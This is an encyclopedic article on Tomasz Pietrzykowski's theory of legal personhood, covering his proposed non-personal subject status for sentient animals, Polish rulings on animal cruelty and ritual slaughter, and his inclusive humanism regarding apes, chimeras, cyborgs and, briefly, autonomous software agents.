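# Tomasz Pietrzykowski on legal personhood for animals and autonomous agents

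## Pietrzykowski's work and the legal idea of a person

Tomasz Pietrzykowski is a Polish legal philosopher at the University of Silesia in Katowice. Much of his work concerns legal personhood, or which beings the law treats as holders of rights and why. He argues that the division of the world into persons and things, which European law inherited from Rome, is too crude for the cases the law now faces. He proposes a third status between the two, the non-personal subject of law, meant mainly for animals that can feel pain and fear. In *Personhood Beyond Humanism*, Pietrzykowski (2018) applies the argument to animals, organisms that mix human and animal material, people with artificial body parts, and autonomous software and robots.

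Pietrzykowski has taught at the University of Silesia since 2003, when he received his doctorate, and is a professor in its Department of Legal Theory and Philosophy of Law. According to the law firm SPCG's profile *Tomasz Pietrzykowski*, he was also Voivode of the Silesian Province, the central government's representative there, from 2005 to 2007. He became the university's vice-rector for international and domestic cooperation in 2016, and its notice *New university authorities in term 2020-2024* (2020) lists him in the same post for another four years. He also works on animal law in practice, supervising a student law clinic that is the only one in Poland to advise on the subject, according to Global Animal Law's profile *Tomasz Pietrzykowski*. He has long sat on the national ethics committee for animal experiments. He was once its deputy chairman, and a 2023 biography from the university's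 press, Wydawnictwo Uniwersytetu Śląskiego, lists him as chairman.

### Subjects, persons and things

A subject of law is anything that can have rights or duties of its own. An object of law is something over which others have rights or duties. For example, the owner of a house is a subject, and the house is an object. European lawyers have long equated this distinction with the one between persons and things, so that being a subject of law means being a person. In *Ludzkie, niezbyt ludzkie* ("Human, Not Too Human"), the Polish essay that contains the fullest version of his argument, Pietrzykowski (2016) traces this view to the Roman jurist Gaius, who wrote that all law concerns persons, things or actions.

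The law distinguishes two kinds of person. Natural persons are human beings, whom the law recognises from birth to death. Juristic persons are organisations or funds, such as companies, municipalities and churches, to which the law gives rights and duties separate from those of the people involved in them. Both categories have changed over time. Pietrzykowski and Stancioli (2016) point out in *New Approaches to the Personhood in Law* that legal systems for centuries refused personhood to slaves, captives, women and newborns whose fathers had not yet accepted them. The juristic person emerged in late Roman law, and medieval church lawyers worked out most of its theory.

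The Polish jurist Józef Nowacki defined a subject of law as a being with the capacity for all the rights and duties that the law contains. Pietrzykowski objects that on this definition there may be no subjects at all, because nobody has every capacity in every branch of law. Someone who can appear as the victim in a criminal trial, for example, may be unable to apply for a driving licence or stand for parliament. He therefore requires only the capacity for at least one kind of right or duty, in any branch of law. A being that could be the victim of a crime would then be a subject of law even if it could not own, sign or owe anything.

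Someone can also have rights without duties, as a newborn or a patient in a permanent vegetative state does. Pietrzykowski calls the capacity to have legally protected interests the passive side of subjecthood, and the capacity to answer for breaches of duty the active side. Moral philosophers make the same distinction between moral patients and moral agents, though not all of them accept that anyone can be a patient without being an agent. Kant held that a dog has no claim of its own, and that a person who is cruel to it wrongs other human beings because cruelty damages the character on which they depend.

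Lawyers have had their own version of this dispute for almost two hundred years. Under the interest theory, a right protects some good of its holder, while under the will theory it protects the holder's freedom to choose. The will theory has trouble explaining the rights of infants, who cannot make legal choices, and rights that nobody can waive. Pietrzykowski argues that each theory fits some rights and not others. The ban on selling oneself into slavery protects a good that the legislator has fixed in advance, whatever the holder wants, while the right to marry leaves the decision to the holder. A holder of the first kind of right therefore needs only to be capable of having the interest it protects, while a holder of the second kind must understand that the right exists and what options it gives.

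Following the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, Pietrzykowski divides the active side into the capacity to be liable for a wrong and the capacity to perform legally effective acts, such as making a contract. A bankrupt company, for example, still has its debts while a trustee manages them. The textbook formula "capable of rights and duties" thus combines several capacities that an adult human being usually has together but that other beings may have separately.

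### Juridical humanism

A being becomes a legal subject only when legal rules make it one, whatever its capacities. Pietrzykowski draws on the Danish jurist Alf Ross, who imagined an island tribe whose members believe that a man who eats the chief's food becomes *tû-tû* and needs purification. No such condition exists, but the word links the act to what the tribe will do about it. Ross thought that most legal concepts work this way. A legislator can therefore attach rights to anything. Pietrzykowski's example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand. He dates its recognition as a legal subject to 2012 and explains it as a convenient way to settle a long dispute between Māori tribes and the government.

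Still, he denies that such a convention is arbitrary. Legislators have reasons for it, which come from a worldview they share with their culture and often leave unstated. He faults theories that look only at the legal rule, or only at the social practice of treating something as a subject, because they leave out this worldview. He calls the worldview behind modern Western law juridical humanism.

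It consists of three beliefs. The first, about value, is that human good is the purpose of law and that every human being has an inborn dignity that requires treating them as a subject. The second, about what exists, underlies the first. It holds that human beings differ from the rest of nature in kind, not merely in degree. The third, about knowledge, is the one people notice least. It holds that the line between human beings and everything else is sharp and that one can always see it.

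Pietrzykowski finds the doctrine expressed openly, mostly in Polish sources. The Roman jurist Hermogenian wrote that all law exists for the sake of human beings, and his words are carved on the colonnade of the Supreme Court in Warsaw. Article 30 of the Polish constitution derives all rights and freedoms from human dignity. In a 1997 judgment on abortion, the Constitutional Tribunal went further and held that "only people can be proper subjects of rights and duties" (in translation) in a democratic state under the rule of law. Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to recognition as a person before the law, supports his wider claim about Western law, but he mostly illustrates that claim and does little to prove it by comparing countries.

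Pietrzykowski is critical of the doctrine. He draws on the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who called humanism a superstition and suspected that crocodiles would have invented "crocodilism" if they could express their feelings.

According to Pietrzykowski, the legal personhood of companies does not contradict the idea that law exists for human beings alone, because humans and companies are persons for different reasons. Each human being has a moral claim to recognition that the legislator must respect, while companies are recognised for pragmatic reasons, because separate rights and liabilities help people to trade, share risk and cooperate. He illustrates this with a thought experiment. If there were no human beings, companies would have no purpose and could not act, but if there were no companies, human beings would still be persons, though they could do less together.

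Legal practice supports his view. Owners sell, merge and liquidate companies every day without objection, whereas even a sale of flats "with the tenants" causes moral outrage. In 2008 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down a rule that let the authorities shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly on the ground that it would turn the passengers into mere objects of a rescue operation, reasoning that no court would apply to a company facing liquidation.

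Pietrzykowski divides the legal idea of a person into three levels. The bottom level holds the philosophical assumptions about whose law it is and for whom it exists, which today means juridical humanism. The middle level holds the general categories of natural and juristic person. The top level holds the roles that particular branches of law create, such as taxpayer, defendant, shareholder or victim. The middle level is shaped by both the practical needs of the branches above and the assumptions below, and a change on any level can force changes on the others. Only a being that counts as a subject at the middle level can fill a role at the top. A legislator who wanted a dog to count legally as the victim of a crime would first have to make it a subject at the middle level, which would conflict with the assumptions at the bottom.

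### Four anomalies

Pietrzykowski thinks the bottom level is breaking down, and he describes the process in terms taken from Thomas Kuhn, the American philosopher of science. Kuhn used "paradigm" for the beliefs, values and theories with which a scientific community sets and solves its puzzles, and "anomaly" for a finding that doesn't fit them. Scientists can ignore anomalies or patch the theory, but enough serious ones cause a crisis. Kuhn added that the pressure may come from other disciplines, that replacing a paradigm can take generations, and that scientists don't abandon one, however serious the anomalies, until a rival is available. Pietrzykowski thinks all of this holds for the law of persons, where the pressure comes from biology, neuroscience and computing, and no mature rival has appeared.

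Pietrzykowski's anomalies challenge different beliefs. Animals challenge the belief that humans differ from them in kind, since research on their brains and behaviour points to a continuum of consciousness that includes the human mind. Some animals also have richer mental lives than some human beings whom the law counts as persons. Hybrids, which combine human and animal material in their genetic code, and chimeras, which combine it in their tissues or organs, challenge the belief that one can always tell who is human. So do cyborgs, human beings with artificial parts, once the implants begin to replace pieces of the brain.

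Artificial agents, meaning programs and machines that choose their own means to goals set by others, fit the list less well. Pietrzykowski says that some of the legal problems they cause might be best solved by some kind of separate legal subjecthood. But he also explains that juridical humanism readily creates persons for practical purposes. A robot with the standing of a company would be one more juristic person serving human interests. It would become an anomaly only if it had interests of its own, and he describes the technology of his day as still very far from science fiction.

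Pietrzykowski's use of Kuhn also has a limit, because a discovery about pigs cannot contradict a statute that classes them as things in the way an observation can contradict a scientific theory. It can contradict only the belief that made the statute seem reasonable. The talk of anomalies therefore depends on Pietrzykowski's claim that legal rules rest on beliefs about the world. A lawyer who thinks that human beings may simply prefer their own kind, with no theory about their place in nature, will not feel the same pressure from such discoveries.

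Pietrzykowski calls the essay a very preliminary outline and says it offers no ready-made legal theory. He wants to start a discussion and will be content if readers think the matter over, even critically. He is more tentative about his remedy than about his diagnosis. He writes of the "inevitability" of leaving the human-centred view behind, and expects that law at the end of this century may differ more from late twentieth-century law than that law did from nineteenth-century law.

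### From an article to a book

The idea of the non-personal subject first appeared in 2013, in an article that Pietrzykowski wrote with the zoologist Andrzej Elżanowski for the Polish journal *Forum Prawnicze*. Several papers followed, and in February 2016 the collection with Brunello Stancioli, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil. It opens with Pietrzykowski's essay on the discontents of juridical humanism and closes with his essay on two kinds of right-holder. In their introduction, Pietrzykowski and Stancioli warn against believing that the concept of a person has finished evolving. The Polish essay, also from 2016, whose title plays on Nietzsche's *Human, All Too Human*, joined these pieces into one argument.

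Pietrzykowski's next collection, with the legal theorist Visa Kurki, was *Legal Personhood: Animals, Artificial Intelligence and the Unborn*, published in March 2017 (Kurki and Pietrzykowski 2017). The book addresses what legal personality is and who should have it. Legal theorists had paid the subject little attention for at least fifty years, but both questions had become topical. Campaigners were asking courts to recognise animals as persons, and progress with driverless cars had led people to ask whether the car itself should be liable for the damage it does.

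The ten chapters fall into three parts:

| Part | Chapters |
|---|---|
| Identifying the Legal Person | Bartosz Brożek on the history and many senses of "person"; Ngaire Naffine on the legal person as an abstraction from the male case; Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo on individualism and privacy in EU law |
| Persons, Animals and Machines | Pietrzykowski on non-personal subjects; Kurki on why things can hold rights; Rafał Michalczak on animals and software agents as rivals for recognition |
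| Humanity, Personhood and Bioethics | Laura Palazzani on person and human being in bioethics; Silva on detaching personhood from human nature; Barbosa-Fohrmann and colleagues on extreme mental disability and animals; Bielska-Brodziak and colleagues on sex and personhood in Polish law |

Wookey (2018), in a review headed *Legal Personhood*, sees shared expertise as the benefit of discussing apes, programs and foetuses in one book, since a development in one field can guide another. The grouping also makes sense logically, because the three cases separate traits that occur together in an adult human being: membership of the species, the capacity to feel and the ability to act on reasons. With an adult, nobody needs to ask which of these makes a person. But a foetus belongs to the species before it has any mental life, an ape feels but does not belong to the species, and a program may act competently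 with neither trait.

The volume fulfils this promise unevenly. In a review, Zibner (2018) praised the theoretical part but found the treatment of artificial intelligence "vague and half-empty", and could not see what the chapter on sex had to do with the rest. Although the subtitle mentions the unborn, no chapter title does. The central part matters most for Pietrzykowski's later work because the editors already disagree there. Kurki argues that holding rights is not what makes someone a legal person, whereas Pietrzykowski keeps the link between rights and subjecthood but loosens the link between subjecthood and personhood.

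*Personhood Beyond Humanism*, a 115-page book, followed in mid-2018. After an introduction, its chapters keep the order of the Polish essay: "What Is Legal Personhood?", a chapter on juridical humanism, another on its decline, and "Neminem Laedere: Looking for a Way Out", named after the Roman precept to harm no one. The first of these titles refers to legal *subjecthood* in Polish, but the English version replaces it with "personhood", although Pietrzykowski's proposed way out depends on distinguishing the two.

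## Non-personal subjects of law: a third status for animals

Pietrzykowski's case for a third status begins with sentience, the capacity for conscious experience such as pain, fear or distress. A sentient being has interests of its own because its life can go better or worse for it. Pain is bad for a pig, for example, whether or not anyone values the pig. An old building, like any other thing, has no interests, and the law protects it because people value it. In *Foundations of Animal Law*, Pietrzykowski (2023) attributes sentience to vertebrates, including fish, and to octopuses and other cephalopods, but he finds no good evidence of it in insects.

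The other traditional category, the person, does not fit animals either. A legal person can own property, hold political rights, make contracts and answer for wrongs, and almost none of this is useful to a pig. Pietrzykowski argues that newborns, who cannot do these things for themselves, are still persons because the law guarantees all human beings equal protection, however much their abilities differ. The legal personality of companies is also unsuitable because it serves human interests, whereas a legal status for animals would limit what people may do. In *Against Dignity*, Pietrzykowski (2021) calls natural personhood "too much" for animals and juristic personhood "not enough".

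His last step is to reject what he calls the Gaian tradition, which equates "subject of law" with "person". A lawyer who accepts this tradition must either call a pig a person or deny that the pig can have rights. Without it, a being can be a subject of law but not a person. Polish law already comes close to this by giving some organisations rights and duties but not legal personality. Pietrzykowski thinks only a "mental barrier" keeps lawyers from doing something similar for living beings.

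Visa Kurki, Pietrzykowski's co-editor, doubts that the tradition goes back to Gaius. In *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations*, Kurki (2017) points out that Gaius mentioned slaves both as persons and as things, and probably used his three headings only to organize a textbook. The strict opposition between persons and things came much later. The German jurist Hermann Vultejus seems to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons, and nineteenth-century scholars such as Savigny then equated the person with the holder of rights. Kurki's history weakens the label more than the argument, because modern lawyers do equate the two, regardless of where the idea began.

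### The dereification gap

Several countries have already taken animals out of the legal category of things. Germany and Austria did so first, followed by Poland in 1997 and France in 2015. The Polish jurist Ewa Łętowska called this change "dereification" to distinguish it from making animals persons. Under Article 1 of the Polish Animal Protection Act, an animal is a living creature capable of suffering and not a thing, and people owe it respect, protection and care. But its second paragraph applies the rules on things to animals, with suitable adjustments, where the Act has no rule of its own.

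Pietrzykowski argues for large adjustments. Because the Polish clause is in a separate statute rather than the civil code, he thinks it applies to every branch of law. He would replace the owner's right with a right of custody. Someone who abandoned a dog would keep all their duties towards it until another person took them on. A divorcing couple's dog would go to whichever spouse suited it better, regardless of who had paid for it, by a cautious analogy with child custody. If the authorities took an animal away from an abuser, the abuser could not complain of expropriation.

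If the courts accepted all this, a new legal status would add much less. But Pietrzykowski quotes the Polish scholar M. Goettel, who considers the right to an animal identical to ownership in nature and content. Błaszczyk (2024), in *Constitutional protection of property and dereification of animals*, also finds that the Polish rules still let people treat animals as property in practice, for example by trading in them.

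In *Legal dereification of animals*, Pietrzykowski and Lubelska-Sazanów (2025) call the resulting uncertainty the "dereification gap". They describe three ways legislators could close it: design a comprehensive right over animals to replace ownership, give animals some form of personhood, or make them non-personal subjects. They consider the last the most plausible and balanced. The chapter appeared in a research handbook that Pietrzykowski edited with the Finnish scholar Birgitta Wahlberg. According to the University of Silesia's notice *Global handbook on animal law* (2025), Małgorzata Lubelska-Sazanów is also researching a model of animal care that could replace ownership. Such a model is compatible with non-personal status, since a legislator could change what keepers may do with animals and also give the animals a right of their own.

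### A single right

A non-personal subject has just one right, the right to be taken into account. What this right covers depends on the animal's nature, but Pietrzykowski thinks it would normally include the animal's interests in staying alive, keeping its body intact and avoiding physical suffering and distress. Anyone making a decision that seriously affects the animal must consider these interests, and nobody may harm these interests without a sufficient and proportionate reason.

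The right can give way because people have rights and interests too, and Pietrzykowski does not place the animal's interests above theirs. He handles the conflict as lawyers handle conflicts between two people's interests. Legislators can settle some cases in advance with fixed rules, and courts must weigh the rest on their facts. For that weighing, Pietrzykowski borrows the test of proportionality, which courts already use when rights collide. A human interest may prevail only if it meets three conditions:

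- **Necessity:** people cannot satisfy the human interest without harming the animal's.
- **Least harm:** they have chosen the method that costs the animal least.
- **Proportion:** the human interest is not too trivial compared with what the animal loses.

The fattening of geese and ducks for foie gras shows that people can apply the last condition differently. Poland bans the practice, and Pietrzykowski attributes the ban to the extreme suffering involved and the triviality of the purpose. France protects it as part of its cultural and culinary heritage. Pietrzykowski accepts that people can weigh the same facts differently, and says that proportionality does not guarantee a particular result.

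Pietrzykowski would enforce the right in three ways. Legislators would have to weigh animals' interests when making rules that affect animals, and he thinks this requires including the new status in the constitution. Courts and other authorities would have to consider whether people had respected those interests, especially where no precise rule existed. He compares this duty, up to a point, to the constitutional duty to respect human dignity. Finally, a public ombudsman, like those for children or patients, would supervise compliance and could start proceedings on an animal's behalf.

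Ownership would also have to change, since Pietrzykowski thinks a subject of law should not be someone's property. In his 2016 essay he proposed something closer to guardianship, and wanted sales, leases and similar contracts to take account of the animal's interests as well as the parties'. By 2023 he was more cautious, calling immunity from ownership only a "possible element" of the status and describing a new legal relation that would combine elements of ownership, guardianship and custody.

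### Who is the victim of cruelty?

In a judgment of 16 January 2014 (V KK 370/13), the Polish Supreme Court had to decide who the victim is when someone commits the crime of cruelty to an animal. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, a victim is a natural or legal person whose legal interests the offence directly violated or threatened. The court found it obvious that an animal is not a person and so cannot be the victim. It accepted that an animal is not a thing either, but relied on the clause that applies the rules on things to animals. It reasoned that people can therefore own and possess animals, and that because the law protects owners and possessors, the victim of cruelty is primarily the animal's owner or possessor.

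This leads to an odd result when owners abuse their own animals, which Pietrzykowski says is very often the case. A man who beats his own dog would be both the offender and the main victim. Pietrzykowski adds that the Act protects all vertebrates, including those with no owner, and does not protect invertebrates, even when an owner would suffer from their loss. Neither rule makes sense if the Act's purpose is to protect owners. The Act also lets animal welfare organisations exercise the victim's rights in court, but on the prevailing view they do so for the human owner, not the animal.

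If the dog were a non-personal subject, it would itself be the victim. An organisation or the ombudsman could represent it at the trial, against its owner if necessary. The legislator would still have to amend the definition of a victim, which mentions only natural and legal persons. The dog would probably have no claim for damages, because Pietrzykowski thinks that civil liability, which mainly concerns property, suits animals much less well. The new status would not by itself increase the penalty for cruelty.

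Foreign courts have also assumed that only persons can have rights, but have reached opposite results. In 2014 a New York court refused to free a chimpanzee called Tommy, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties and so are not persons. Two years later, a court in Mendoza, Argentina, ruled in favour of a chimpanzee called Cecilia. It held that great apes are legal persons who cannot act for themselves. Under the status Pietrzykowski proposes, a court could have protected either animal without deciding whether it was a person.

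### Slaughter without stunning

Slaughter without stunning tests the right against a serious human interest. Jewish and Muslim rites may require the slaughterer to cut the throat of a conscious animal. Lis and Pietrzykowski (2015) trace the Polish dispute in *Animals as Objects of Ritual Slaughter*. Parliament abolished the religious exemption from stunning in 2002, but the agriculture minister restored it by regulation two years later. A large export trade in kosher and halal meat then developed. In 2012 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the regulation because it contradicted the statute. Parliament then rejected a government bill to restore the exemption, and Jewish organisations complained to the Tribunal that the ban violated their freedom of religion.

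The Tribunal agreed with them on 10 December 2014. The Polish constitution allows limits on religious practice only to protect state security, public order, health, morals or the freedoms and rights of others. The judges considered only morals seriously relevant, and found that morality did not require the ban. They reasoned that society accepts industrial slaughter and hunting, although both cause pain. They also doubted that animal welfare is a matter of morality, and that ritual slaughter is clearly more painful than ordinary slaughter. The ruling also covered meat for export, although the complainants had asked only for an exemption to supply communities in Poland. Five of the fifteen judges dissented in whole or in part, and two more rejected the ruling's reasoning.

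Exports do badly on the test of proportionality. The government defended its bill mainly by citing the industry's profits, but companies can also make money by selling meat from stunned animals. The philosopher Jan Woleński added that the Polish constitution does not protect the religious practice of people abroad. The answer is less clear for believers in Poland. If their rite requires a conscious animal, they cannot perform it without the harm, and their interest in it is not trivial. Several countries require slaughterers to stun the animal immediately after the cut, which would reduce its suffering if the religious authorities accept it. The test thus seems to favour a narrow exemption for local communities, which most of the dissenting judges also wanted. Lis and Pietrzykowski are harsher, regarding extreme suffering as an unavoidable part of the method and calling the ruling morally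 and legally wrong.

The facts are also in dispute. *Ritual slaughter is inhumane* reports that the animal's agony usually lasts 20 to 80 seconds, and cites studies in which stunning the animal first did not affect how fast or how fully it bled. *Jewish Ritual Slaughter in Poland* presents the Jewish view that God commanded this method to spare animals suffering and that no other is as humane. *The Prohibition of Ritual Slaughter* treats the ban as unacceptable state interference in religious freedom. The Tribunal could have accepted the strongest evidence of pain and still ruled for the complainants, because it gave the animal's interests no independent weight.

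Pietrzykowski's status would change that. If the constitution gave animals a right, defenders of the ban could argue that it protected the "rights of others", and the judges would have to weigh one right against another. The comparison with hunting would also be much weaker. Each practice would need its own justification, so the pain hunting causes would be a reason to re-examine hunting, not to permit slaughter without stunning.

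### Sentience instead of dignity

The Tribunal linked religious freedom to the inherent dignity of every human being. Recognising animals' dignity in law, as Switzerland and Liechtenstein do, could give animals a comparable foundation, but Pietrzykowski rejects this approach. He compares dignity to Alf Ross's *tû-tû*, because the word "dignity" links a fact (being human) to a conclusion about how to treat someone without naming anything observable.

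He also raises practical objections. Human dignity does not come in degrees. If legislators extended it to chimpanzees, most animals would still be classed as things. If they allowed degrees of dignity, people with severe disabilities might lose their equal standing. A separate animal dignity would avoid both problems but would also forbid some treatment that doesn't harm the animal. Swiss law already invokes dignity against ridiculing animals, for instance by dressing or shaving them, even when they don't suffer.

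The comparison with *tû-tû* is a weaker argument than these practical points because Ross made the same criticism of the word "right", which Pietrzykowski's own proposal relies on. His better argument is that people can check for sentience. A vet can examine a dog to see whether a procedure distresses it, but nobody can check whether the procedure violates the dog's dignity.

The existing text closest to Pietrzykowski's proposal is a draft amendment to the Finnish constitution by the Finnish Animal Rights Law Society. It would require all decisions that significantly affect animals' living conditions to take account of their interests and individual needs. Pietrzykowski approves of the central idea but objects to the draft's presumption that every animal is sentient until science shows otherwise.

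The Polish constitution has no such provision. Pietrzykowski tries to derive protection for animals from its clauses on the environment and public morality. Błaszczyk replies that the environmental clauses protect species, not individual animals, and that the morality clauses protect animals only as a means of preserving human morals. The constitution does protect property, including rights over animals, so in his view human interests are likely to prevail in any conflict.

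Polish administrative courts sometimes use language close to Pietrzykowski's. He quotes a court in Poznań that spoke of every animal's right to expect understanding and even respect from humans. *From Legal Protection Towards Animal Rights* (2022) also found fairly progressive elements in these courts' decisions. According to the introduction (*Wstęp*) to a 2026 issue of *Radca Prawny. Zeszyty Naukowe*, a more recent search by Filip Prusik-Serbinowski found that the courts use terms implying that animals are subjects only sporadically, and often without explaining the assumptions behind them. Change may have to come from the legislator. The amendments to the Animal Protection Act that Wieczorek (2026) proposes in *O lepsze jutro dla zwierząt* ("For a Better Tomorrow for Animals") include a distinct legal status for animals.

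### Is a third category necessary?

Kurki's theory suggests that it may not be. Kurki starts from the interest theory, on which someone has a right when a legal duty protects their interests. Lawyers rely on this theory when they say that a small child has a right not to be beaten. The law also forbids people to beat dogs, so on this theory dogs already have rights, though weaker ones. They can have these rights even though they are property. South Carolina's slave code of 1740 treated slaves as property but fined anyone who wilfully murdered one, which on the interest theory gave slaves a right.

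Kurki also denies that everything must be either a person or a thing. He thinks "thing" is most useful as a term for property, and some beings have been neither persons nor property. Outlaws, for example, lost the rights of persons, but nobody could buy or sell them. In a later book, which Pietrzykowski considers the most sophisticated proposal in the field, Kurki divides legal personhood into separate elements. The passive ones include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned and the capacity to be the victim of a crime. The active ones include making contracts and being legally responsible for wrongs. A legislator can grant some elements without the others, and could recognize dogs as victims in criminal law without creating a new kind of legal subject.

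Pietrzykowski accepts most of this analysis and describes the status he proposes as a small selection of Kurki's elements. The remaining disagreement is about whether that selection needs a name. In theory it does not, since parliament could redefine "victim", create an ombudsman and abolish the ownership of animals in three separate laws. The case for a name is practical. The Polish Supreme Court found no place for the animal among persons, so it applied the rules about things. A named status would give judges an alternative to those rules in cases that parliament had not foreseen. It would also identify whose interests a general constitutional duty protects.

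As another alternative, the American lawyer David Favre would treat animals as "living property", a fourth kind of property alongside land, movable goods and intellectual property, but with rights against their owners. This would change existing law less than Pietrzykowski's plan, and his recent caution about ownership has brought their positions closer.

### A right that people can outweigh

Supporters of animal rights have a more basic objection to laws that weigh animal suffering against human benefit. *Beyond animal welfare* criticises these laws because people tend to interpret "unnecessary suffering" in the light of their own interests, and systematic harm continues under regulation. On the animal rights view, which the philosopher Tom Regan developed, nobody may use an animal as a means to human ends, however humanely. The right Pietrzykowski proposes is open to the same criticism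 because it also depends on weighing. He describes human dignity as immune to balancing, but his non-personal subjects have no such protection.

Polish law supports this worry. The Animal Protection Act bans unjustified killing, but Pietrzykowski himself observes that the permitted reasons include industrial slaughter and hunting for entertainment. If courts accepted these purposes as sufficient justification under the new status, animals would gain very little.

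Weighing interests can also produce firm limits. Polish law forbids experiments that cause severe and probably long-lasting pain that nobody can relieve, whatever their scientific value. Legislators could add more such rules, and Pietrzykowski expects courts to tighten standards gradually as they review how people use animals.

Pietrzykowski concedes that courts and officials may play down the weaker status, leaving animals no better off. He calls this the most important weakness of his approach, but thinks that law cannot move far ahead of public attitudes and should be flexible enough to follow them as they improve. This flexibility makes the proposal easier to enact, but the right would be weakest where the public is most attached to a harmful practice. A strict court might find much of industrial farming unlawful, since people could satisfy many of the interests it serves with less harm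 to animals, while a court that followed prevailing attitudes would probably allow most of it.

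## Who should count as a person: humans, apes, chimeras and embryos

A person's basic rights would be harder to override than an animal's right to have its interests weighed, so it matters who counts as a person. Modern law has a single test for natural persons: membership of the species *Homo sapiens*. It includes every human being, however limited their mental life, and excludes all other creatures. Pietrzykowski considers three possible justifications for the test and rejects them all.

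One is the metaphysical view that God or nature has given human beings a special status, whatever capacities a particular human has. Pietrzykowski doesn't try to refute this belief. He says it may satisfy those who hold it but gives everyone else no reason to agree. He moves on rather quickly, since some religious philosophers argue for human uniqueness from premises they expect outsiders to accept.

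Another justification is that human beings have subdued the other animals and may therefore put their own interests first. Pietrzykowski calls this "brutal species chauvinism" (in translation) and denies that it is an ethical argument. The same reasoning would let any group do as it liked with whomever it dominated.

The remaining argument for the species test is that human beings typically have the traits that make someone a person, such as self-awareness and the ability to direct one's own conduct, and that nothing else does. Pietrzykowski thinks this is the only real ethical reason for the test, but that science and technology are making the claim look more and more false. Some human beings, such as newborns and people with advanced dementia, lack these traits, but it is much less clear that any non-human has them. In his essay on two kinds of right-holder, which the blog post *Species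 Rights* (2015) quotes at length, Pietrzykowski asks whether any non-human creature has the mental qualities needed for personal rights, and says that the answer "still seems negative". His case against the claim that only humans have these traits therefore depends mainly on beings that do not exist yet.

### Species neutralism

If species has no moral importance in itself, the simplest reform is to base personhood on psychological capacities instead. Pietrzykowski calls this view species neutralism. It would count any animal, chimera or machine with the relevant capacities, which include at least sentience, as a person, and would exclude humans who lack them. Bioethicists have a similar dispute. According to Segerdahl's *Who belongs to us?*, one of the field's two dominant positions counts every biological human being as a member of the moral community, including embryos and people with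 advanced dementia.

Pietrzykowski regards neutralism as the clearest philosophical basis for campaigns to make animals persons, and he finds its rejection of species chauvinism attractive. But he thinks it overlooks how much typical human beings differ from other animals. Typical humans combine sentience with self-awareness, reflection on themselves and complex plans for their lives, to a degree that no other known creature approaches. Ignoring this difference would be the opposite of the old mistake of ignoring what humans and animals share. The objection works only against neutralists who treat sentience as enough for personhood, because those who set a higher threshold already take the difference into account.

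He also argues that law needs general categories. People mature at different ages, but the law gives them all adult rights on the same birthday because it could not examine everyone individually. Courts could not examine the mind of every creature either. A list of favoured species, such as great apes and whales, would only repeat the fault of the present test. Not every chimpanzee has the abilities of Washoe, who learned signs from human sign language, and the parrot Alex may not have been typical of parrots. The comparison with age is limited, though, because a mature seventeen-year-old becomes a legal adult within a year, while a creature excluded because of its species stays excluded for life.

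Pietrzykowski's main worry is that if legal status depended on individual capacities, differences between people could become reasons to give them different rights. He considers the equal legal status of all human beings perhaps the greatest achievement of Western legal culture, but a fragile one. It spread only in the last two centuries, with most of the progress in the last few decades. He quotes the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner: "If chimpanzees equal human infants, human infants equal chimpanzees." Someone who accepts the comparison might decide to treat chimpanzees better, or might decide that infants need no better treatment than chimpanzees get.

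His historical example is eugenics, whose supporters wanted to base people's status and rights on what they took to be modern biology. Legislators in Scandinavia, the United States and elsewhere acted on their ideas in the first half of the twentieth century. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld the compulsory sterilisation of people with intellectual disabilities. This history is a good reason to distrust confident legal conclusions drawn from the science of the day. It is a weaker argument for the species test, because being human and already legal persons did not protect the victims.

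How much neutralism threatens people depends on the threshold its supporters set for personhood. If sentience is enough, newborns and nearly all people with severe disabilities remain persons, and every pig becomes one. If self-awareness is required, neither pigs nor newborns qualify. Pietrzykowski describes neutralism as using the sentience threshold, but his fears for human equality mostly apply to the self-awareness threshold.

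### The rules of inclusive humanism

Pietrzykowski's own position keeps half of the species test. He accepts that every human being is a person, but points out that it does not follow that a being who isn't human cannot be one. Pietrzykowski calls this position inclusive humanism, in contrast to the "exclusive and exceptionalist" humanism of current law. It amounts to four rules:

1. Every human being is a person, at least from birth until brain death. Nobody can rebut this by proving that someone lacks the capacities of a person, only by proving that the being is not human.
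2. A non-human being is a person only if it, or its kind, has the psychological capacities of a person.
3. The law presumes that sentient animals and human-animal mixtures are non-personal subjects. Evidence of a person's capacities can rebut this presumption.
4. A human organism that the law does not recognise as a person is a non-personal subject and never a thing.

He has used several names for this compromise. In *Chimery i hybrydy* ("Chimeras and Hybrids"), Pietrzykowski (2015) called it a "modestly specist approach to personhood". *Towards modest naturalization of personhood in law* (Pietrzykowski 2017) presents it as a way to reconcile scientific progress with lawyers' ethical and practical concerns, and contrasts it with more extreme forms of naturalisation. The word "modest" fits because findings about minds would decide the status of animals and other non-humans, while human beings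 would remain persons regardless.

The table applies the three positions to seven cases. Where neutralism gives two answers, the result depends on the threshold.

| Case | Juridical humanism | Species neutralism | Inclusive humanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Person | Person if sentience is enough; not if the test is self-awareness | Person |
| Anencephalic infant, born without most of the brain | Person, or a thing where the law denies it that status | Thing | Person or non-personal subject |
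| Early embryo | Person or thing, depending on the legislator | Thing | Non-personal subject, unless the law already makes it a person |
| Pig | Thing, or something to which the rules on things apply | Person if sentience is enough; not if the test is self-awareness | Non-personal subject |
| Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to communicate with symbols | As for a pig | Person if his abilities meet the threshold | Non-personal subject, unless evidence shows the capacities of a person |
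| Human-animal chimera with self-awareness | Person if lawyers class it as human, otherwise a thing | Person | Person, at the latest once someone proves its capacities |
| Heavily cyborgised human | Person as long as lawyers class them as human | Person as long as the capacities last | Person, either as a human or because of their capacities |

### Apes, chimeras and cyborgs

Pietrzykowski calls animals like Kanzi "near-persons". He admits that a rule for a whole species may misclassify some exceptional individuals, and that the line between persons and non-personal subjects is partly conventional, since Kanzi could do things that no newborn can. In their 2013 article, *Animals as Non-personal Carriers*, he and Elżanowski were more generous, accepting that great apes may "with some limitations" be treated as persons.

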